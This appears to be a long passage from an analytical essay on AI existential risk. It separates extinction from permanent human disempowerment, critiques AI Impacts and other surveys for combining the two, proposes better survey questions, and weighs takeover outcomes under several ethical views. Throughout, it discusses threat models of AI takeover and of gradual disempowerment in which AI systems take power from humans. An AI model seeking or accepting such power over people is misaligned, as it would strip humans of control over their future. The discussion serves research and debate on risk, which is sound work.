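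Greaves is wary of removing value judgments from the definition of existential catastrophe, since people discuss these events because they would be so bad. She allows that a writer can pick out the important cases in descriptive terms, though this makes the definition narrower. One such description would be "AI systems hold all the power and humans are alive". People who disagree about how bad that would be could at least agree on whether it had happened.

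The last objection is that control is not the same as value. Humans could keep control and waste the future, or lose it to AI systems that did something wonderful. MacAskill's series starts from the first possibility, that a future in which we survive could still fall far short of the best possible one. If people in control would achieve only 10% of the best possible future's value, AI systems that achieved 5% would be half as good as people, but the difference would be five percentage points of what was possible. Ord's examples of dystopias that people choose for themselves include one in which humanity, while still in control, deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel.

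So disempowerment is strong grounds for expecting an existential catastrophe only if AI systems would probably use their power badly. Carlsmith's argument is sound on this point because he treats the step from disempowerment to catastrophe as a separate premise and gives it a probability. An argument that defined disempowerment as a catastrophe would skip that step, which optimists about AI successors reject.

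### Three levels of doom

Nesov avoids the word "existential" and sorts outcomes by how humans fare. The three levels in *Levels of Doom* are eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. Eutopia is the future he wants, in which people can grow without a fixed limit. They might move to a non-biological substrate, where they could think faster, save copies of their minds and run several at once. They would direct these changes themselves, with no treatment forced on them. Those who preferred to stay ordinary biological humans would keep reasonable resources, and nobody would die of old age unwillingly.

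By this standard the protected Earth and the ban on growth are both disempowerment. The single galaxy probably is too, since it sets a fixed, though very distant, limit on how much people can ever matter. The AI civilisation with considered human values may or may not be. If those values included letting people grow up to join it, the result might be eutopia. If it produced unimaginable happiness elsewhere but kept humans as they are, it would not be a catastrophe by Greaves's test, but Nesov could still object to the limit on human growth.

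He warns that people who fail to distinguish the levels can switch claims without noticing. Campaigners do this when they retreat from extinction to existential risk when challenged, and supporters of AI do something similar. Someone who wants superintelligence for its own sake may defend it as a source of abundance and stability, and treat the difference between eutopia and disempowerment as a detail. Arguing that extinction would be bad has little effect on such a person, who considers it unlikely and beside the point.

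A forecaster can also make the opposite switch, defending a high probability of losing control and then describing the consequences as though he had defended a high probability of death. In both cases, the speaker combines the probability of one outcome with the severity of another. Using the wider category is fair when the speaker gives each outcome its own probability and argues separately that each would be terrible. Someone who believes that disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction isn't retreating when she says so, but she needs to argue for it.

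### Losing influence without a takeover

If permanent loss of control is what matters, it shouldn't make much difference whether AI systems seized power or people gave it up piece by piece. Kulveit and colleagues make this claim about AI gradually replacing people in the economy, culture and government. Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of the American economy and pay for labour about 60%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode people's roles as both consumers and workers. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, including vast calculations that no human could follow, for ends unrelated to humans.

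They call the result an existential catastrophe partly because powerless people might be unable to keep themselves alive. They also argue that even if the quality of life never dropped below today's, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards its own ends, which they, citing Ord, consider an enormous loss of potential. A bloodless takeover counts as an existential catastrophe for the same reason, and in both cases the argument would fail if the AI-run economy turned out to be full of good lives.

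They expect the loss to be permanent because a society staffed by AI would not depend on people. Past societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but all of them needed people to work and fight, and tended to collapse when they could not meet basic human needs. This difference explains why a bad system might last much longer than any before it, but it doesn't show that nobody could ever reform it.

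A gradual loss of power that people consent to can be an existential catastrophe without being a takeover. Redwood Research's definition of takeover excludes power that people trade away, and voters or shareholders might approve each step of a gradual handover. None of the main definitions of existential catastrophe excludes losses that people consent to, and Ord means to include them, since he counts dystopias that people choose.

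A gradual loss of power fits less easily into definitions that require an event. Suppose humanity loses a fifth of its remaining expected value in each of 11 steps. Together the steps destroy 91% of the original value, but no single step comes close to Greaves's 50% threshold, let alone 90%. She discusses an alternative that compares the objective chances at two dates, so that the whole period can count as a catastrophe even if no day in it does. Convergence Analysis likewise argues that an existential catastrophe can be slow and need not look like one to those living through it. When Ord discusses climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, however long the effects take to arrive. Bostrom's "whimpers" were also slow, and he thought such a process might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so the only feasible way to avoid one might be never to start it.

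In gradual disempowerment, it is hard to know when people have lost the ability to take power back. A coup by AI systems would at least be noticeable afterwards. People who had delegated nearly everything to AI might believe for decades that they could still reverse it, and might have no reason to test that belief during that time.

### Which disagreements are about words

Suppose two people agree that AI systems will confine humanity to a pleasant Earth and fill the rest of space with nothing of value, and also agree how much worse this is than a future under human control. If they still disagree about whether to call it an existential catastrophe, they disagree only about words. The same is true of the choice between a 50% and a 90% threshold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest avoiding much of the confusion by saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because everybody understands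 the term. "Permanent disempowerment" is clumsier but also describes what happens to people.

Other disagreements would remain whatever words people used. People differ over whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources, whether lives that never begin are a loss, and whether it matters in itself that humans direct their own future, even if AI systems would direct it equally well. They also disagree about what AI systems would do with everything beyond Earth, a factual question that nobody can check yet.

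A hypothetical gamble can show how much these views of value differ. Suppose humanity could either keep the pleasant Earth for certain or gamble on controlling the whole reachable universe, with extinction if it lost. Someone who maximises expected value and thinks the pleasant Earth has 1.5% of the value of the larger future, as on the logarithmic scale above, should accept up to a 98.5% chance of extinction. Someone who cares only about the people alive on Earth now, and thinks they would gain little from more galaxies, should refuse almost any risk of extinction.

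## How surveys combine extinction with disempowerment

The most widely quoted survey figures for AI risk come from a question that combines two outcomes. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its best-known question, it asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher might answer 10% because they think AI could kill everyone, or because they think it could rule over eight billion healthy people.

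### The 2023 survey and its wordings

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the survey that made the question famous. In autumn 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 took part. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random:

| What AI researchers gave a probability for, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
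|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment. They differ only in the time limit and the cause, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the risk is extinction.

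The comparison does show that these estimates aren't firm. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. But the researchers asked about losing control gave higher estimates on average. With this many respondents, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and Grace and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction in 2022. Perhaps people think of more ways for things to go wrong when a question names a particular cause.

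Nearly all respondents also estimated how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would be for humanity in the long run if someone builds it. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

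Grace and colleagues suggest that most of what respondents meant by "extremely bad" may have been extinction or disempowerment, because the answers to the two questions are close. The medians support this better than the means do. In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was little more than half the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. Some researchers may have thought of a comfortable life under AI rule as disempowerment but not as extremely bad. The format may also have lowered the answers for "extremely bad", since respondents had to leave some probability for four other outcomes. In 2022 the same two questions, with the same wording, had much closer means, 14% and 15.7%, so the 2023 gap is weak evidence about what respondents had in mind.

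Even Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, sometimes mention only extinction when they describe the result. They report it under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and describe their table as estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. A journalist who copied either phrase would present a figure for extinction or disempowerment as a figure for extinction alone.

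### The current figures

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the survey in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

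On the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered and the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median has doubled since 2023, but the mean has risen by only about two percentage points, so "AI researchers think the risk has doubled" would be a poor summary. The median reaches 10% once half of respondents answer 10% or more, and in 2023 between 41% and 51% did, depending on the version. Since many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a fairly small change of opinion near the middle can move the median from one to the other.

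These are the latest figures from this series, but the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

Portfolio warns readers that the figures are not the chance of extinction alone. Readers can still miss the difference when someone cites the survey next to estimates of extinction. The Czech site Smartmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, first reports the views of current and former staff of AI companies on the chance of extinction, including one estimate of at least 10%. It then presents the AI Impacts survey, which has a median of 10%, as a broader sample. Smartmania gives the question's wording correctly, but the two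 10% figures seem to agree even though the survey's figure also covers disempowerment.

Researchers can give a substantial probability to an extreme outcome without making it their main worry. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers are compatible with a median probability estimate of 10%, because respondents were reporting their concerns rather than estimating probabilities.

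### The same pair of outcomes in other surveys

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

Their figures are probably higher than the AI researchers' because the two groups are different kinds of people. Many of them chose this work because they thought the danger was great, and those who agreed to have their answers published may differ from those who did not. Their question is also worded differently. It sets a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it omits "similarly severe", so respondents have less reason to exclude disempowerment that leaves people comfortable. The totals don't show how much each difference matters.

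*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of another self-selected group, the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, they answered a version of the AI Impacts question that added "unimpeded" in parentheses and offered ranges instead of a blank for a number. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference from the AI researchers' answers partly to who came to the event, partly to the changed question, and partly to the two years of AI progress since the 2023 survey.

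*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, five times each. The paper notes that the answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including published surveys of experts. The result therefore can't confirm those surveys, but it adds one more 10% figure labelled "existential risk", which readers may mistake for a chance of extinction.

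### Surveys that ask about deaths, collapse or lost value

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has used more precise outcomes. For its 2022 tournament, it defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

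IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure for extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The medians for a catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, were higher, at about 12% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters. Neither event includes a takeover that leaves nearly everybody alive, so a forecaster could expect AI to take all power from humans and still give both events a probability close to zero.

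The institute still asks about the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. In the late spring of 2026, it asked experts and forecasters about an AI disaster on that scale, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

In 2024 the institute published an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree try to work out why. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics estimated the probability of human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's population or economy stays tiny for at least a million years. The median probability of AI causing either by 2100 was about 20% in the concerned group and about 0.1% among the sceptics. As a check, the institute also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die.

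The outcome in the second half of that definition is permanent, like disempowerment, but the definition leaves out the case that matters most here, in which AI systems rule a rich world with eight billion people in it. Humanity would then be neither extinct nor in collapse. So the 20% and AI Impacts' 18.3% cover different outcomes and come from different respondents, although people often cite both as estimates of "existential risk".

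Rob Bensinger of MIRI instead asked about the value of the future. In his 2021 survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk estimated how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median was 20% for too little technical research on AI safety and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

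A survey question about the value of the future can cover futures in which humans survive comfortably, as well as ones in which they keep some power but use it badly because of AI. In a discussion of the results, one commenter suggested that some respondents gave high probabilities because they think small differences in how humanity sets things up could have huge effects on the future. Someone who thinks this could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. The commenter also noted that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had found notably lower figures. The broader question could explain part of that difference, and so could the choice of respondents.

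The table compares the event in each survey. The last column considers a takeover after which billions of people live comfortably without power.

| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median | Mean | Do comfortable survivors without power count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment | AI researchers | 10% | 18.3% | Only if the respondent considers this similarly severe |
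| Existential Security summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 attendees | 25% | 34% | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | AI experts | 3% | No figure | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2024 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 11 concerned participants | 20% | No figure | No |
| Bensinger, 2021 | The future loses most of its possible value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 44 people working on AI risk | 30% | 40% | Yes, if the respondent thinks this loses enough value |

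"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller than any of these. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Such outcomes included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, while the institute's definition requires the deaths of at least one in ten. A single severe hurricane can cause losses of $100 billion. These ratings matter to governments and insurers, but they don't measure how likely AI is to end humanity or rule it.

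### What people make of separate questions

Some public polls ask about the two dangers separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a poll of 1,770 American adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. In that poll, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it.

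At least 10% of those adults must therefore have considered loss of control likely but not the destruction of humanity. The true share could be larger, because some people may have considered destruction likely but not loss of control. The poll measured how many people find each outcome likely, so its percentages can't be compared with the researchers' probabilities. Neither outcome quite matches extinction or disempowerment. People could lose control of an AI only briefly, and some respondents may have taken "destroy humanity" to mean the end of civilisation rather than extinction.

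People also disagree about what the words mean. In the Effective Altruism Forum poll, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. They weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 60% to just over 90%. But the result is a reason to doubt that AI researchers agree on which kinds of disempowerment are "similarly severe" to extinction. If many of them exclude disempowerment in which people survive comfortably, the AI Impacts figures may leave out much of the probability they give to permanent disempowerment.

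### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Most published criticism of the AI Impacts survey concerns other problems. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in *Scientific American*, objected that asking about extinction or severe disempowerment in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. It connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. The movement's critics think its speculation distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

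In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that half of respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. The detailed question about extinction or disempowerment came at the end. The researchers also tested their questions on people who explained aloud what they thought each one meant. These are good precautions, but they don't remove the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of some other improbable events. AI researchers may be more used to probabilities, but nobody has shown that wording doesn't affect their answers.

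The other main objection is that worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. Only 15% of the people invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) answered, and one reader suspected that researchers with little concern about AI had not bothered. AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal or high for such a large survey, and that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. It knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, but thinks this is probably rare.

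It also has evidence from the answers. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if those who left or skipped the question were the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of a strong fear of AI.

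This is persuasive evidence that a small group of campaigners did not produce the result. It doesn't show what the other 85% think, and in 2024 about 90% of the people invited did not respond. If all of those nonrespondents would have put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment below 10%, only about 4% of the people invited would have put it at 10% or more. That assumption is almost certainly too extreme, but the claim that half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more depends on respondents and nonrespondents having similar views.

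The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment, so its result would cover both even if the introduction were more neutral and every AI researcher in the world answered honestly.

### Why nobody can split the answers afterwards

Suppose a researcher answers 10%. If *e* is her probability that AI causes extinction, and *d* is her probability that it causes similarly severe disempowerment with people still alive, then

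*e* + *d* = 10%.

A respondent who gives a combined probability of 10% might think extinction 9% likely and disempowerment 1% likely, or the reverse. If disempowerment killed nobody, she would expect nine times as many deaths in the first case as in the second, but the survey would record 10% in both.

Filling the gap with someone else's estimate of what follows a takeover would attribute to the respondent an opinion she never gave. Greenblatt puts extinction after a takeover at 25%, which would turn the respondent's 10% into 2.5%, while someone who thinks survival almost impossible would turn it into nearly 10%. Either calculation also assumes that she was thinking only of takeovers, although the question covers any extinction that AI advances might cause, including through a plague that people design with AI's help.

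Averages over many people don't solve this. Since every respondent's two probabilities add up to her answer, the 2024 mean for extinction alone could be anything from 0 to 18.3%. Medians are even less helpful, because they don't add up. Imagine three respondents:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second respondent | 0% | 10% | 10% |
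| Third respondent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The median combined answer is 10%, even though the median answer for each outcome separately is 0%. So a 10% median in a real survey doesn't imply that the typical researcher gives either extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability.

Researchers could also ask one random group about extinction alone and another about both outcomes, then subtract one mean from the other. This would work if people's answers were consistent, but the 2023 survey suggests they may not be. Its mean estimates were 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances and 19.4% for the same outcomes caused by loss of control. Subtracting the second from the first implies a minus 3.2% chance that AI causes either outcome in a way other than through loss of control. Researchers therefore need to ask the same people about each outcome.

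### Questions that would separate them

A future survey could replace the one combined question with six:

1. What is the probability that, before 2100, AI systems gain effectively all power over the world without humans having agreed to it?
2. Suppose this happens. What is the probability that, as a result, no human is alive 50 years later?
3. Suppose this happens. What percentage of the people alive at the time would you expect it to kill within 50 years, averaging over everything that might follow?
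4. Suppose this happens and most people are still alive 50 years later. What is the probability that most of them are living at least as well as people do today?
5. What is the probability that, before 2100, AI causes human extinction without first taking power, for example by helping someone to make a plague?
6. What is the probability that, before 2100, people permanently lose any real say over the future to AI systems in some other way, for example by handing over power step by step, and are still alive afterwards?

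The survey would also have to tell respondents whether uploaded minds count as living people. It could count only people with living human bodies, then ask respondents who expect uploading how their answers would change if uploads counted. A fifty-year limit is a compromise, because a shorter one would miss slow extinctions and one as long as Greenblatt's 300 years would include deaths that today's forecasters can hardly imagine.

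Suppose a respondent answers 10% to the first question, 30% to the second, 1% to the fifth and 4% to the sixth. Her probability of extinction from AI is 10% × 30% + 1%, or 4%. If she thinks people would never regain power after a takeover, her probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 10% + 1% + 4%, or 15%. Her answer to the third question gives the deaths she expects from a takeover, which can't be calculated from either total.

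AI Impacts could also keep its old question, so that its results stay comparable with those since 2022. People sometimes give a higher total when a question lists the possibilities one by one, so half of respondents should see the old question first and the rest last. If our respondent answered 5% to the old question and 15% in total to the new ones, AI Impacts could ask her why. She might not have thought of a gradual loss of power until she read about it. Or she might have left living comfortably under AI rule out of her answer to the old question because she thinks it is nowhere near as severe as extinction.

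## How much priority the risk keeps under different ethical views

Someone who has separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and loss of power still has to decide how bad each outcome would be. Greenblatt's claim that the death toll hardly matters in practice applies only to what the Redwood Research notes call "typical worldviews". A simple formula helps to show which worldviews he is right about:

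expected loss = P(takeover) × [*a* × *k* + *b* × (1 − *k*) × *h* + *c* × (1 − *v*)]

Here *k* is the share of living people whom a takeover kills, *h* is the share of their lives' value that survivors lose, and *v* is the value of the long-term future under AI rule as a fraction of its value under human control. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* depend on a person's ethics. Someone who cares only about deaths sets *b* and *c* to zero, while someone who cares only about the long-term future sets *a* and *b* to zero, so the number of deaths doesn't affect the result.

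### Deaths and the lives of survivors

The table assumes a world of 8.2 billion people. The probabilities are invented, and the pandemic is there for comparison.

| Danger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 20% chance of a takeover that kills everyone | 1.64 billion |
| 20% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity | 820 million |
| 20% chance of a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity | 164 million |
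| 1% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone | 82 million |

Even if a takeover kills only a tenth of humanity, it causes twice as many expected deaths as the pandemic. The two are equal if a takeover kills 5% of people. But this ranking depends on the 20% chance of takeover. If the chance were 1% and a takeover killed a tenth of humanity, expected deaths would be 8.2 million, a tenth of the pandemic's.

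Most people also care how survivors live. Suppose a takeover kills a tenth of humanity and the survivors lose half the value of their lives. If each death counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per person is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, or 55% of the loss if everyone died. If AI rule instead made the survivors' lives about 11% better, their gains would cancel out the deaths in this calculation. Many people would reject that result because it lets benefits to the survivors make up for killing 820 million others.

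The value of *h* also depends on what would have happened without a takeover. If people would have kept control and lived 1,400 years with AI medicine, as Bostrom assumes in his paper on timing, survivors who get 40 years lose about 97% of their remaining lives. Sparing nine tenths of humanity would then hardly reduce the loss. If people would otherwise have lived as they do now, survivors who live ordinary lives lose nothing. So the more someone hopes to gain from AI under human control, the less it should reassure her that a misaligned AI would let people live out their natural lives.

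### The long-term future

For someone who thinks value is proportional to resources, *v* is a billionth if survivors keep a billionth of the cosmic endowment and AI systems do nothing of value with the rest. Lowering a 20% chance of takeover by 0.00000002 percentage points would then do as much good as ensuring that survivors kept their billionth.

Changing *v* has a much larger effect:

| Value of an AI-run future compared with a human-run one | Expected long-term loss at a 20% chance of takeover |
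|---|---|
| As bad as the human-run future is good (*v* = −1) | 40% |
| Worthless (*v* = 0) | 20% |
| Half as good (*v* = 0.5) | 10% |
| Nearly as good (*v* = 0.9) | 2% |
| Somewhat better (*v* = 1.2) | A gain of 4% |

A longtermist therefore has much more reason to ask what AI systems would do with the galaxies than how many people they would kill. The main disputes are whether the AIs would be conscious and whether their lives would be good. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill said he was at least 80% confident that many conscious AIs would exist after a takeover. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on AI, expected a single AI that was not conscious. Another participant, David Manheim, was surprised by MacAskill's confidence, because systems without consciousness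 might be simpler to build and more useful.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues for a high *v* partly on the grounds that people imagine a paperclip maker when they should imagine something less alien. Greenblatt replied that Barnett had mostly missed the considerations that matter to utilitarian longtermists, who still had reason to prevent unaligned AIs from controlling resources. Neither has an AI civilisation to observe, so a longtermist has to work with a wide range of values for *v*. If she thinks AI rule is equally likely to be worthless or nearly as good as human rule, *v* averages 0.45 and the expected loss is 11%. That is about half the loss she would expect if she assumed AI rule was worthless, but it is still enormous.

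### Who should change their priorities

The next table compares a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity with one that kills everyone. In each row, the chance of takeover is the same in both cases.

| What a person cares about | Share of the expected loss that remains when a tenth die instead of everyone |
|---|---|
| Total wellbeing over the whole future, in proportion to resources | Nearly all, if AI systems do nothing valuable |
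| The whole future, but with a low upper limit on value | Perhaps less than half, if survivors live very well |
| Deaths of living people | 10% |
| Deaths, plus survivors' loss of half their lives' value | 55% |
| Humans governing themselves | All |
| Preventing suffering | Anything from very little to more than before |

**Longtermists.** Total utilitarians who care about the far future should hardly change their priorities on learning that people would survive. The exception is longtermists who think value has an upper limit. In the symposium, MacAskill describes a happy society that stays in the solar system for five billion years and then ends. A civilisation could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so if value is proportional to resources, this society has less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of all possible value. People should then give it up for a one-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance of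 filling every star, with extinction otherwise. MacAskill thinks taking that gamble would be wild. If value has a limit of the kind common sense suggests, he thinks the happy society would be more than halfway to it.

On that view, survivors who got such a society from an AI would have lost less than half of what was possible, and the expected long-term loss would fall from 20% to below 10%. But the happy people MacAskill describes can do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others, and people whom an AI keeps in a comfortable enclosure might have much less freedom. MacAskill also isn't satisfied with views on which additional goods add less and less value. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, worries that such views lead people to help only those beings whose moral importance is most certain.

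**Person-affecting views.** If a life that never begins is no loss, extinction is bad mainly because it kills the people who are alive. Someone who holds this view should therefore care a great deal about *k* and *h*. But she can't always ignore the long-term future, because a great many beings may still come into existence after a takeover. St Jules sees no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake, but he wants things to go well for anyone who will exist. Because there could be astronomically many future beings, he leans towards improving their lives over preventing extinction. By the same reasoning, a takeover that filled space with miserable AIs could be worse than one that ended all conscious life.

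MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will exist, so we can't benefit particular future people. St Jules replied that, on some person-affecting views, creating a person with a better life is still better than creating a different person with a worse one, even if it is no better than creating nobody.

Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, argued against the idea that adding happy people is neutral. He compared four outcomes, in which the numbers are people's welfare and a dash means that a person never exists:

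| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C seem equally good, since each has three people at the same levels of welfare. C and D contain the same people and have the same total welfare, so a utilitarian should think D at least as good as C. If B were better than A, D would be too. But D only adds a happy person to A, which is supposed to be neutral. So B is no better than A, which Mogensen considers absurd, since B prevents a miserable life and adds two happy ones.

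Lukas Gloor, another participant, denied that anyone has to rank existing and merely possible people on one scale. He thinks the interests of people who may never exist are too undefined for that, and that what we should choose can depend on the alternatives. Mogensen's argument is strong against a person-affecting view that is meant to rank all outcomes, but weaker against someone who thinks of ethics as a set of duties to particular people.

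Someone unsure which side is right can give possible lives a small weight. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Future Matters, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that even a low weight often makes reducing extinction risk highly cost-effective, because so many people could exist in the future. The same would be true of preventing a takeover if *v* is low.

**Family and country.** If deaths are spread evenly, each member of a family has a 20% chance of dying in a takeover that kills everyone, 10% if it kills half of humanity and 2% if it kills a tenth. Someone who cares chiefly about her family should lower the priority she gives the risk almost in proportion to these chances, but 2% is still a large risk to a child.

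To value the risk to a single country, MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use the US government's figure of about $10 million for what Americans will pay to avoid one expected death. At that rate, lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kill every American by a tenth of a percentage point is worth more than $1 trillion. If a takeover would kill a tenth of Americans, the same reduction is worth more than $100 billion. Tremlett doubted whether the figure can be applied to risks this large, since officials designed it for much smaller choices. The figure is at best a rough guide to how much people would pay once they believed in the danger. A patriot would also count the loss of national independence, which a takeover would cause even if it killed no one.

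The formula has no separate term for the value of human self-government. Someone who cares about this can add a fourth term, with its own weight, that equals 1 in every takeover. The number of people who survive should then hardly change how much priority she gives the risk.

Someone might still distinguish between takeovers that people hate and ones that they accept. In a comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, MacAskill expects people in general to feel "pretty fine with it" in most scenarios where humanity loses power. If he is right, *h* may be low. But someone who values self-government can object to its loss even if the population is content, just as she might object to a popular dictator.

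**Suffering.** People who put preventing suffering first may become more worried if they learn that an AI would keep humans alive. One of Hutchinson's readers pointed out that the suffering in extinction would be brief, while people under a superior intelligence might live as animals have lived under humans. But the most important factor on this view is how much suffering there would be among all the beings that AI systems might create, compared with a future under human control.

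Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker who took part in the symposium, gives these risks low priority because he expects suffering to be a very small part of what our descendants choose to do. He is less sure about extreme cases, because maximal suffering seems to him much worse than maximal pleasure is good. A takeover that kills nobody is still important to prevent if misaligned AIs would create more suffering than people would. But preventing it does little to reduce suffering if people would create just as much, for example by mistreating digital minds.

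### Takeover by AI and takeover by people

MacAskill distinguishes the extinction of humans from the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth. An AI takeover might cause the first but would rarely cause the second, because the AI would still be there. If AI disempowers humans, he puts their chance of surviving past 2100 at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. One reader of Hutchinson's post thought extinction was the most likely outcome after disempowerment. But MacAskill's main point doesn't depend on that probability. If AI systems settle space whether or not humans survive, AI safety is mostly about who guides the future rather than whether there is one.

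This makes misaligned AI more like the danger that a few people will use AI to seize control of the world. Hutchinson used to see a clear difference between the two. Human rulers usually find other people useful for their goals, while an AI with alien goals might have no use for anyone. The more likely an AI is to spare people, the smaller that difference becomes. Someone who prizes self-government would lose almost as much under a permanent human dictatorship as under an AI that spared people, unless they were the dictator or one of the dictator's friends.

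Human rulers could even be worse than AI rulers. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that current AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than people, and that people more often profit from behaving badly. It acknowledges that future training for economic work could make AI systems less nice. It also acknowledges that the right comparison is between an AI that would seize power and a person who would, rather than between an average AI and an average person. That makes today's chatbots a weaker guide, because an AI that overthrew humanity would be one whose training had failed in at least one very important way.

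Hutchinson reports that longtermists have shifted their focus from extinction towards concentrated human power. At the Summit on Existential Security, 16 people ranked it first among nine causes, ahead of misaligned AI. She finds some of the reasons sound: AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected ten years ago, and AI is advancing fast enough to outrun governments but slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it. She also suspects less respectable reasons, such as power grabs being easier than extinction to discuss with the public. MacAskill adds that AI safety still gets perhaps ten to a hundred times as much money and labour from this community as human power grabs do. People at the summit were asked where one more capable person should work, so they could rank concentrated power first and still think misaligned AI is the larger problem.

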